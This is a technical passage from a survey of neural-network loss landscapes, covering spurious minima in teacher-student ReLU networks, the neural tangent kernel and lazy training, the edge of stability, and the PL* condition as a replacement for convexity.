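A more serious limitation is that the targets must be chosen to suit the inputs. In the small case, the residuals must balance exactly, and giving the targets a slight slope would destroy the minimum. Ding and colleagues partly removed this restriction. They proved that with one-dimensional inputs and one wide layer of sigmoid neurons, spurious minima occur for a set of targets with positive volume when there are more than five examples.

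If the activation function has a linear piece, as ReLU does, the network can have local minima with positive loss for almost any targets. When every neuron operates within its linear piece, the network computes a linear function of the input, and small changes to the weights leave it linear. A network that computes the best linear fit is then at a local minimum, and its loss is positive unless a linear function fits the data exactly. Ding and colleagues prove this for networks in which every hidden layer is wider than the input.

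They argue that an absence of spurious minima can't explain why training succeeds, because such minima exist. They don't conclude that wide networks are hard to train. How often training ends at a spurious minimum is a separate question that requires experiments.

### Traps in networks with a teacher

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a student network of the form Σᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0), without offsets or output weights. It is trained to match a teacher of the same form, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The loss is the expected squared error over all Gaussian inputs, as if the dataset were infinite. No layer can have as many neurons as such a dataset has examples, so the theorems for wide layers don't apply. Over-parameterised here means the student has more neurons than its teacher.

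They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes up to 20 neurons. This table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum:

| Teacher neurons | Student of the same width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |

The smallest student with a trap had six neurons and a six-neuron teacher, and only 3 of its 1,000 runs got stuck.

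A numerical run stops where the gradient is tiny but not zero, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that these points are close to real minima. At each point, they used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the third derivatives. The bounds show that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. This minimum is spurious because its loss is well above zero, and strict because its Hessian eigenvalues are all positive.

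The proof covers teachers with 6 to 20 neurons. It extends to nearly all teachers of these sizes when the input dimension is high enough, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

In the six-neuron trap, five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.99 along it. The sixth has a component of −0.60 along the remaining teacher neuron, so it points roughly the opposite way and is called anti-aligned.

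To see why it gets stuck, write the ReLU as max(z, 0) = ½z + ½|z|. The student's output is then

½(Σᵢ wᵢ)·x + ½ Σᵢ |wᵢ·x|.

Reversing a neuron's weight vector doesn't change the absolute value of its input, so an anti-aligned neuron can still contribute roughly the right amount to the sum of absolute values. It causes an error only in the linear part, which depends on the sum of all the weight vectors. The other five neurons offset most of this error because each has a component of 0.31 in the direction of the teacher neuron that the anti-aligned neuron opposes. In that direction the weights add up to −0.60 + 5 × 0.31, or about 0.94, compared with 1 for the teacher.

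The repair is nearly complete, with a loss at the trap of 0.025, about 2.5% of the loss of the best constant prediction. To reverse direction, the anti-aligned neuron would have to shrink to zero or rotate through directions where its absolute value no longer fits. Either would raise the loss along the way.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, attribute the traps' stability to this compensation. In small tests with other activations, they found anti-aligned neurons for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, but not for a sigmoid-shaped function with φ(−z) = −φ(z). This fits the explanation, because such a function has no part that stays the same when a neuron is reversed.

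### What an extra neuron changes

The six-neuron trap is no longer a minimum once the network has a seventh neuron. If that neuron has a small length ε and points along the unmatched teacher neuron, the loss falls by about 0.034ε, according to the formulas of Safran and Shamir. The new neuron can then grow to match the teacher neuron without any other neuron having to reverse direction.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved a more general result in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. They split a neuron with weight vector w into two neurons with weight vectors αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. The network's output stays the same because a ReLU neuron's output scales with its weights. If the original point was a spurious minimum, the new point is a saddle for at least one choice of neuron.

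Moving the two halves by equal amounts in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian contributes no curvature. Only the part weighted by the residuals remains. If that part is negative in some direction for the neuron, the loss falls as the halves move apart along that direction. In the original network, the positive Gauss–Newton curvature outweighed this negative curvature.

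The theorem assumes that the student is no wider than the teacher before the split, and that the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most the number of teacher neurons. Safran and colleagues couldn't prove that every minimum satisfies the length condition. They checked it in experiments with 6 to 100 neurons, running gradient descent at least 500 times for each size, and every minimum they found met it. Splitting any neuron at any of these minima would have produced a saddle. But with extra neurons, the loss is no longer convex even close to its global minima.

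The theorem covers old minima carried over into a wider network, but a wider network can also have new ones. The smallest example of a local minimum that Safran and Shamir found with an extra neuron has eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. At that minimum, two students point away from the same teacher neuron. These two students aren't parallel to each other, so they can't have come from splitting one neuron at a local minimum of an eight-neuron network.

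Huang and colleagues classify the traps by their number of anti-aligned neurons. The expected loss depends only on the inner products between weight vectors, so a small set of equations describes its critical points, whatever the input dimension. They solved these equations by assuming that all anti-aligned neurons play the same role, as do all aligned ones. The resulting loss values matched the levels at which simulated training got stuck. For a teacher with 17 neurons, 10,000 runs per width ended as follows:

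| Anti-aligned neurons at the end | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one neuron removes every local minimum that has a single anti-aligned neuron, but some minima with two or more remain. In those that Huang and colleagues describe, the extra neuron overlaps equally with all the teacher neurons that have an anti-aligned student. It seems to fill in partly for each anti-aligned neuron instead of fully replacing one, so it no longer provides a way out of the minimum.

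A second table in the same paper compares training methods and gives different figures. Plain gradient descent reaches the global minimum in 13.25% of runs with 17 students, 64.18% with 18 and only 77.50% with 19. A third count, in an appendix, gives 57.50% with 18. All three counts use the same teacher size and 10,000 runs. With that many runs, chance would typically shift a figure by half a percentage point at most, so it can't account for these gaps, and Huang and colleagues don't explain them.

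The counts may differ in how they classify unfinished runs. A run with no anti-aligned neurons could belong in the top row of the table above even if its loss has not yet reached zero, while a stricter test would count it as a failure. This could explain the lower figure for 19 students but not the higher one for 18.

For 19 students, other evidence favours the figure of 99.63%. The table comparing methods gives a share of 99.48% when the output weights are also trained. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in 1,000 runs at this size, whereas a 22.5% failure rate from traps would have produced about 225. The evidence for 18 students is less consistent. Safran and Shamir found that 20.9% of runs ended at verified traps, compared with 36.88% in the appendix of Huang and colleagues.

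It is also unclear whether the remaining non-global minima are isolated. Huang and colleagues looked for paths between equivalent copies of the same minimum. Without extra neurons, every path crossed a barrier, but with one extra neuron they found paths of apparently constant loss and concluded that the minima had merged into flat, connected sets. Yet the minima that Safran and Shamir verified with one extra neuron have only positive Hessian eigenvalues, so the loss must rise along any path away from them. Either the flat paths belong to different minima, or they have barriers too low for the calculation to detect.

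Two extra neurons are not always enough. Huang and colleagues still saw some runs get trapped when a 22-neuron student learned from a 20-neuron teacher. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with one extra neuron, the share of trapped runs grew from 0.1% for an eight-neuron teacher to 49.1% for a 19-neuron one. The number of extra neurons needed therefore probably grows with the size of the teacher, though at these sizes it is far smaller than the theorems for wide layers would require.

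## Wide networks as linear models near their starting weights

Wide networks can have spurious minima, but training visits only a small part of the landscape. In 2018 researchers began to study just the region around the random starting weights. In that region, a wide enough network is almost a linear function of its weights. Its squared loss is therefore almost a convex quadratic, and gradient descent can reduce it to zero. This result depends on the step size and on how the network scales its output. Networks trained in the usual way often leave the region.

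### The tangent kernel

Let w₀ be the starting weights. For weights close to w₀, the first-order expansion of the network's output is

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can be a complicated function of the input x. If the expansion were exact, the squared loss would be a convex quadratic, with the same Hessian everywhere.

With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the velocity −∇L = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇fⱼ. The residual on example i then changes at the rate

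drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼrⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the n × n matrix K, called the tangent kernel. Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step that corrects the output on example j also changes the output on example i. The equation holds for any differentiable network, but K usually changes as the weights move.

If K stays constant, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). When the smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as e^(−2λ_min·t). K has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton matrix, so training converges fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

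The kernel also shows where gradient descent can get stuck. The squared length of the loss gradient is Σᵢⱼ rᵢKᵢⱼrⱼ, which is at least 2λ_min·L, so a point where λ_min is positive can be critical only if its loss is zero. The three-example sigmoid network with a spurious minimum at any width is consistent with this. At that minimum every incoming weight is zero, so to first order, a small change to the weights can only add a linear function of x to the output. K therefore has a zero eigenvalue, and the residuals ⅓, −⅔ and ⅓ lie along the corresponding eigenvector.

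### An example with one training constraint

Take a network of m neurons without activations or offsets, and give it the single input 1 with target 1. Its output is

f = (1/√m) Σ aᵢbᵢ,

and all 2m weights start as independent standard normal numbers. With m = 1, this is the network whose loss is ½(ab − 1)².

The derivative of f is bᵢ/√m with respect to aᵢ, and aᵢ/√m with respect to bᵢ. There is only one example, so the tangent kernel is a single number:

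K = (1/m) Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²).

This is an average of m terms whose mean is 2, so K starts close to 2 in a wide network. The only nonzero entries in the Hessian of f are those pairing each aᵢ with its own bᵢ, and they equal 1/√m. The eigenvalues are therefore 1/√m and −1/√m, each occurring m times. As the network gets wider, the initial gradient of f stays about the same length while the curvature of f shrinks.

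The Hessian of the loss is ∇f∇fᵀ + r∇²f, where r = f − 1 is the residual. At m = 10,000 it has one eigenvalue near 2, and the other 19,999 lie between −0.01|r| and 0.01|r|. The landscape looks like a long trough, steep in one direction and almost level in all the others. It still isn't convex, because 9,999 of the eigenvalues equal exactly −0.01|r|, which is negative wherever the residual isn't zero. Adding neurons weakens the negative curvature but increases the number of directions that have it.

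Suppose the output starts at 0. The gradient has length √2, so the weights need to move a distance of about 1/√2, or 0.71, to raise the output to 1. The starting weight vector has length 141, and a typical weight changes by 0.005. The error of the linear model is at most half the curvature times the squared distance, which is ½ × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0025, so the linear approximation is accurate to about 0.25% throughout training.

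The kernel changes even less. With very small steps, K² − 4f²/m stays constant during descent, so K rises from 2 to √(4 + 4/m):

| Neurons m | Typical deviation of K from 2 at the start | Most negative curvature when r = −1 | Rise in K during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.000001 |

In the one-neuron network, by contrast, descent from (1, 0) raises K from 1 to √5, or about 2.24.

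### Constancy in deeper networks

The same scaling appears in networks with activations. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, start with one hidden layer whose output is a sum over m neurons divided by √m. Each neuron contributes about 1/m to the squared length of the gradient, so the total is of order 1. Each neuron's curvature acts only on its own weights, so the curvatures don't add up, and the largest eigenvalue of the network's Hessian is the largest contribution from a single neuron, which is of order 1/√m.

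Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian shrinks at this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result holds within any fixed distance of the random starting weights. But if a non-linear function follows the last sum, the network keeps curvature of order 1 at any width. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has a similar effect. A classifier's softmax function doesn't cause this problem, because it can count as part of the loss.

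Jacot and colleagues had already proved that, as the hidden layers of a fully connected network with smooth activations become infinitely wide, K at the random starting weights approaches a fixed matrix that doesn't depend on the random draw. In the same limit, K stays at this matrix for any fixed length of training. They also showed that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs of length 1 if the activation is not a polynomial, so λ_min is positive for distinct inputs.

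Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a version for large finite widths that holds throughout training. It requires the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, to be positive and the step size to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The outputs of the network and its linear model then differ by at most order 1/√m.

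In their experiments on 128 MNIST images, the change in K shrank roughly in proportion to 1/m, as it does in the example. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its loss and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear model throughout training. In general, the gap between a network and its linear model grew with dataset size and shrank with width.

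### How wide is wide enough

A proof of convergence at finite width requires the smallest eigenvalue of K to stay well above zero. Du, Poczós and colleagues gave such a proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and fixed output weights in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018). Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. If the width is at least of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, then with high probability over the starting weights, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

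The proof relies on K staying close to its starting value as long as no neuron moves further than about λ₀/n². A ReLU neuron's contribution to K changes only if the neuron switches on or off for some example. If every neuron moves less than a distance R, only the few neurons whose input was already within R of zero can switch.

While K stays close to its initial value, the loss shrinks exponentially, so the gradients shrink toward zero. Each neuron's weights can therefore move a total distance of only about n/(λ₀√m). When m exceeds n⁶/λ₀⁴, this distance is less than λ₀/n², so K stays close to its initial value and the loss keeps shrinking exponentially throughout training.

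Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. Some such condition is necessary because zero loss is impossible when two identical inputs have different targets. A ReLU network without offsets also has to double its output when its input doubles, so it can't fit arbitrary targets for both.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the theory to deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. They describe the landscape near the starting weights as "almost convex". They prove that the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, so the region contains no critical points with positive loss. A function can have this property without being convex.

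The required widths were enormous at first, and later proofs reduced them. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, cut the power of n for deep networks from 24 to 8. For one hidden layer, *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) needs a width of order n²/λ₀². With a smooth activation, *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) needs only about n^1.5 weights in total. This table gives the powers of n alone for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and all other factors:

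| Proof | Network | Requirement | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, ReLU | n²⁴ neurons per layer | 10⁷² |
| Zou and Gu | deep, ReLU | n⁸ neurons per layer | 10²⁴ |
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| *Bounding the Width* | one hidden layer | n² neurons | 10⁶ |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization* | one hidden layer, smooth | n^1.5 weights | about 32,000 |

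The ignored factors can matter a great deal. Zou and Gu show that λ₀ is at least of order φ/n², where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs. If λ₀ is that small, Du and colleagues' bound grows from n⁶ to n¹⁴.

Classification can need far less width, because the network only has to get the sign of its output right. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) prove in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* that the width need only grow as a power of the logarithm of n. The required width also depends on the margin with which the limiting kernel separates the classes, so labels that are hard to separate still require a wide network.

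Other proofs don't use the linear approximation. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output, and the other layers can be narrow, but its convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent ends at a global minimum.

### Output scale

The linearised regime depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width. If the network in the example divided its sum by m instead of √m, the tangent kernel would be about 2/m and the curvature of f would be 1/m. By the first-order estimate, the weights would have to move about half the length of the starting weight vector to fit the target. The linear model isn't accurate over that distance at any width. The mean-field limit, a different infinite-width description, applies to this scaling.

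Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a general criterion. Training is lazy, meaning that the network stays close to its linear model, if

κ = (size of the residual) × (curvature of f) / (squared length of the gradient of f)

is much less than 1. For the example with m = 10,000 and a residual of −1, κ is 0.01/2 = 0.005. When the network divides by m, κ is about ½ at every width.

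A narrow network can be lazy too. Chizat and colleagues prove that almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy when its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. For example, suppose a single neuron has output 100ab, starts at a = 1 and b = 0, and is trained to output 1. Then b only has to rise to about 0.01, a barely changes, and the tangent kernel changes by 0.02%. If the output is ab instead, the kernel more than doubles from the same starting point.

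Liu and colleagues object that this rescaling doesn't explain what happens in ordinary wide networks. Multiplying the output by 100 has the same effect as dividing the target by 100, so the network has less to learn. In a wide network with the usual scaling, the residual starts at order 1, and κ is small because the curvature is low. They also point out that the total distance the weights move doesn't shrink with width, even though each weight barely changes. Rescaling the output and widening the network can both make κ small, but widening does so when the output is divided by √m, not when it is divided by m.

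Laziness can also make training fail. If there are more constraints than weights, the linear model usually can't fit the data. Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training then converges to a local minimum, which may not be a global one. They trained student networks with 50 ReLU neurons to match a three-neuron teacher on an unlimited supply of random inputs. The students had far more neurons than they needed, but still fewer weights than constraints. Large starting weights made training lazy, and the loss ended clearly above zero. When the starting weights were small, the neurons moved further and the loss came close to zero.

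### Real networks against their linear models

If laziness were the reason that practical networks train well, their linear models should train equally well. Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with widened versions of two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet. They made the networks lazy by multiplying the output by ten million:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
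|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Training the lazy networks was an almost convex problem, yet they fitted far less of the training set than the standard networks did. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's eigenvalues, which differ so much in size that errors along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues barely shrink in any practical training time. Standard training of these networks must benefit from something that the linear model lacks.

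*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared many finite networks with their infinite-width kernels on the same images. For fully connected networks, the kernels had better test accuracy than single finite networks, and averaging the outputs of several finite networks closed the gap. For convolutional networks that average over all positions before the output, finite networks did better than the kernels. The linear model of such a network was still below 90% training accuracy after more than 10 million steps. Large step sizes and penalties on large weights made even wide networks behave differently from their kernels, and often improved accuracy.

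These results don't contradict the close match that Lee and colleagues found in their 2019 experiments, which used very wide networks and steps small enough to approximate continuous descent. Chizat and colleagues accept that standard networks become lazy as the width of every layer approaches infinity, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

Feature learning is one likely reason for the difference. A network's hidden neurons compute features of the input, and training normally adapts these features to the task. In the linearised regime, the features are the gradients ∇f at the random starting weights, and training only finds the best way to combine them. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises this regime because the kernel is frozen, so nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its outputs evolve.

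Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden neuron's activity changes less during training as the network gets wider, but that together these changes still have a significant effect on the output. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud (2025) challenges the conclusion that hidden activations stay constant in infinitely wide networks.

### Large steps

The linearised regime also requires small steps. In the example, each step of size η multiplies the linear model's residual by 1 − ηK, so the residual shrinks only if K is below 2/η, the usual limit on the curvature. Since K is 2, the linear model diverges for any step size above 1.

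The network itself can recover. While the residual is small, it grows just as in the linear model. Once it is large, each step changes the kernel by about

−(ηr²/m)(4 − ηK).

If η is below 4/K, this change is negative, so the kernel falls until ηK is less than 2. The residual then starts to shrink.

With m = 10,000, a step size of 1.5 and an output that starts at 0, the residual at first roughly doubles and changes sign at each step. After seven steps it reaches 56, and the loss has climbed from 0.5 to about 1,600. By then the kernel is falling fast, and it ends near 0.15 as the loss goes to zero. The weights have left the region where the linear model holds and settled in a much flatter part of the valley. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this effect in 2020 and named it the catapult. Width doesn't prevent it, because the residual grows until r² is comparable to m, which takes only a few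 more steps with a million neurons.

Even when training starts out stable, it often doesn't stay in the linearised regime. The sharpness of the loss, which is its largest Hessian eigenvalue, stays constant for a linear model with squared error. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts that Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness changes in real networks. When they trained with a fixed step size η and used the full training set at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stopped rising. The loss then fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. This behaviour is called the edge of stability, and it occurs across many architectures, datasets and loss functions.

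The edge of stability is evidence against both the linear model and a quadratic landscape. When the residuals are small, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of K, so a large rise in sharpness late in training means the kernel has changed. In real networks, the sharpness can hover around 2/η without training diverging because the curvature changes as the weights move.

According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if the level at which it would stabilise is above its starting value and the effective step size leaves room for it to increase. The limit of 2/η applies to descent on the full training set. With small random batches, the sharpness of the full loss can be misleading, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), which measures curvature along the batch gradients instead.

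### Fine-tuning of language models

Recent work applies the tangent kernel mostly to fine-tuning, in which a large language model already trained on general text is trained further on a narrower task. The starting weights are then not random, and the model may need only small changes. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in this setting for wide enough networks that include transformer decoders, the building blocks of most language models.

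Experiments suggest that fine-tuning can be close to lazy. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a test of laziness on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, and cites earlier work in which kernel behaviour depended on the prompts and the scale of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, which makes training lazy by design. The method's success therefore shows that lazy fine-tuning can work, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy.

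*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured the kernel during fine-tuning and found that its size changed but its direction hardly did. The cosine similarity between the kernels before and after was above 0.99, where 1 means that they are proportional. However, small eigenvalues can change a lot without lowering the cosine much, because the largest eigenvalues dominate it. If a kernel has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and the smaller one doubles while the eigenvectors stay the same, the similarity is still 0.995. The error along the smaller one's eigenvector then shrinks twice as fast, which matters because the small eigenvalues determine how long training takes to finish.

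All of this evidence comes from models that start with pretrained weights. A kernel that stays fixed from random initialization can't explain how pretraining builds those models' features.

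## Why the landscape is still not convex, and the condition that replaces convexity

Near its random starting weights, a wide network is almost linear, and its squared loss is almost a convex quadratic. Researchers disagree about whether the loss can be called convex. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, describe having far more weights than training data as "a setting that guarantees convexity and dramatically simplifies the landscape". Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that convexity is the wrong framework for over-parameterised systems, which have more weights than training constraints, even in a small region around a solution. The argument against convexity starts from the shape of the set of weights that fit the data.

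### The surface of solutions

A network with N weights and one output is trained on n examples, where N is larger than n. Fitting each example exactly gives one equation in the N weights. Each equation generally lowers the dimension of the set of solutions by one, so the weights that fit all n examples should form a surface of dimension N − n.

Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activations. The proof treats the n residuals as a map from weights to lists of n numbers. By Sard's theorem, almost every list is regular, meaning that the gradients ∇f₁, …, ∇fₙ are linearly independent wherever the residuals take those values. If the list of zeros is not regular, an arbitrarily small change to the targets makes it regular. The implicit function theorem then shows that the weights where all residuals are zero form a smooth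 surface of dimension N − n.

The surface is empty if the network can't fit the data. Cooper rules this out for a smoothed version of ReLU when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. A narrower network may still fit its data. If a network with 1,200 weights fits 500 examples, its solutions generally form a 700-dimensional surface.

At a solution every residual is zero, which leaves only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. This part has n positive eigenvalues and N − n zero ones, so the loss has no negative curvature at the solution itself, though it usually has some right next to it.

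The loss isn't convex in any ball, however small, around a solution where the surface of solutions curves. Some straight lines between solutions in the ball leave the surface, and the loss along them rises from zero and comes back down. A convex function that is zero at both ends of a line can't rise above zero between them. In a linear model the surface is flat and contains all these lines, so the argument doesn't apply, but a non-linear network generally has a curved surface.

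For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the solutions near (1, 1) lie on the curve ab = 1. This table follows chords between a point on the curve and its mirror image, with a and b swapped:

| One end of the chord | Loss at the midpoint | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue there |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.158 | −0.56 |
| (1.1, 0.909) | 0.00004 | −0.009 |
| (1.01, 0.990) | 0.000000005 | −0.0001 |

The loss rises along the chord no matter how short it is. But the rise shrinks with roughly the fourth power of the chord's length, so the loss is only very slightly non-convex close to (1, 1).

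Liu and colleagues also argue from the Hessian. With a single constraint, the Hessian is ∇f∇fᵀ + r∇²f, where the residual r is positive on one side of the solution surface and negative on the other. If ∇²f has at least three non-zero eigenvalues, two of them have the same sign, so on one side of the surface r∇²f curves downwards in both of those directions. The Gauss–Newton part, ∇f∇fᵀ, adds upward curvature in only one direction, so it can't cancel both. With n constraints, they require ∇²fᵢ to have more than 2n non-zero eigenvalues for at least one example. Widening a network usually makes this condition easier to meet, because it adds eigenvalues without adding constraints.

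When constraints outnumber weights, by contrast, minima are generally isolated points with positive curvature in every direction, so the loss is convex near each one. ReLU networks with trainable output weights are an exception, because rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights gives a curve of equally good minima regardless of the number of examples.

### One neuron too many

Extra neurons can also destroy local convexity when a student network learns from a teacher network. The student is over-parameterised if it has more neurons than the teacher. Safran and colleagues studied students that are sums of ReLU neurons without output weights, so they don't have this rescaling freedom.

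If the student has exactly as many neurons as the teacher, each global minimum matches every student neuron to a different teacher neuron, so a teacher with six neurons gives 720 isolated global minima. Safran and colleagues prove that the curvature at each is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. The loss is therefore strictly convex near each global minimum, even though it isn't convex overall.

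With one extra student neuron, two student neurons can share a teacher neuron v, with weight vectors αv and (1 − α)v. Safran and colleagues prove that in this case there is negative curvature arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no student neuron is zero. Varying α traces a straight line segment, so the negative curvature isn't caused by a curved set of solutions.

The two sharing neurons can lower the loss by moving apart, as the halves of a split neuron do at a spurious minimum. For example, if a third student neuron is slightly too short, the network's output is too low on many inputs. Moving the two neurons apart raises the output a little because the ReLU bends upwards.

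### The PL* condition

The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose concerns the size of the gradient instead of the curvature. A loss satisfies the PL* condition on a region, with constant μ > 0, if

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μL(w)

at every point w of the region. (They leave out the factor 2 in their introduction but include it in their proofs.) The letters stand for Polyak and Łojasiewicz, who both published the original condition in 1963, one in Russian and the other in French, according to *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026). Their condition applies everywhere and uses the height of the loss above its minimum. The PL* version applies only in a region and uses the loss itself.

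A critical point in the region must have zero loss, because its gradient is zero. The region therefore contains no spurious minima, flat or strict, and no saddles with positive loss. The condition also guarantees exponential convergence. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μL,

so after time t it is at most e^(−2μt) times its starting value. For finite steps, suppose the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A step of size η, no larger than 1/β, then lowers the loss by at least ½η‖∇L‖², which is at least ημL. After t steps the loss is at most (1 − ημ)ᵗ times its starting value. Convexity plays no part in either calculation.

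Both assume that the weights stay in the region, and the condition itself limits how far they can travel. With very small steps, √L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), which is at least √(μ/2) times the speed ‖∇L‖ at which the weights move. Since √L can't fall below zero, the whole path is no longer than √(2L₀/μ), where L₀ is the starting loss. If the condition holds in a ball of that radius around the starting weights, descent never leaves the ball, and the ball must contain a solution. Liu and colleagues prove the same for finite steps, with a larger ball, and prove a version for small random batches that holds with high probability.

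In the one-neuron example, the squared gradient norm is

‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)(ab − 1)² = 2(a² + b²)L.

PL* therefore holds with μ = ¼ outside a circle of radius ½ around the origin. That region includes the point (1.25, 1.25), where the curvature along one direction is −0.56. The origin is the only point where the condition fails for every positive μ, because the gradient there is zero and the loss is ½.

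The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition has to fail somewhere in this landscape. If it held everywhere, descent would carry every starting point to a solution, and the end point would vary continuously with the start. That is impossible here because the solutions form two separate curves, and a continuous map can't send the connected plane onto both. The global condition is also restrictive. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) shows that a smooth function of N variables that satisfies it everywhere must equal its minimum plus a sum of squares ‖φ(w)‖², where the derivative of φ has full rank at every point. *Glocal Smoothness* (2025) describes the condition as too strong to hold globally for neural networks, but reasonable as a local model.

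### The constant and the tangent kernel

For squared error, the constant μ comes from λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K. The squared gradient norm is at least 2λ_min·L, so PL* holds on any region where λ_min stays above μ. In the one-neuron example, K is the single number a² + b².

Liu and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If λ_min is zero at some point, the condition fails there for targets that put the residuals along the corresponding eigenvector. The sigmoid network with a spurious minimum at every width has such targets.

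They argue that these bad points are rare when weights outnumber constraints. The kernel is singular where the n gradients are linearly dependent, and counting equations suggests that such points form a set of dimension n − 1. In the one-neuron example, this set has dimension zero and consists of the single point at the origin. With 1,200 weights and 500 constraints, its dimension is 499, compared with 700 for the surface of solutions.

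This count assumes a smooth network without special structure, and it can be far off for ReLU networks. A single ReLU neuron that is off for every example has a kernel of zero, and the weights for which this happens fill a region of the landscape. Even for smooth networks, λ_min can be very small near the singular set, and the guaranteed convergence rate is then very slow.

In a wide network, the starting weights are far from the singular set. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the starting weights with high probability, and the kernel barely changes within a fixed distance of them, so the eigenvalue stays positive throughout a ball of that radius. In the linear network with 10,000 neurons and one constraint, the kernel is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 10,000, so PL* fails only when every weight is zero. That point is about 141 away from the starting weights,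 while training moves them about 0.71. The bound √(2L₀/μ), with μ = 2 and a starting loss L₀ of ½, also gives 0.71.

For general smooth networks, the width that Liu and colleagues need is much larger. With one hidden layer it is of order

nR⁸/(λ₀ − μ)²,

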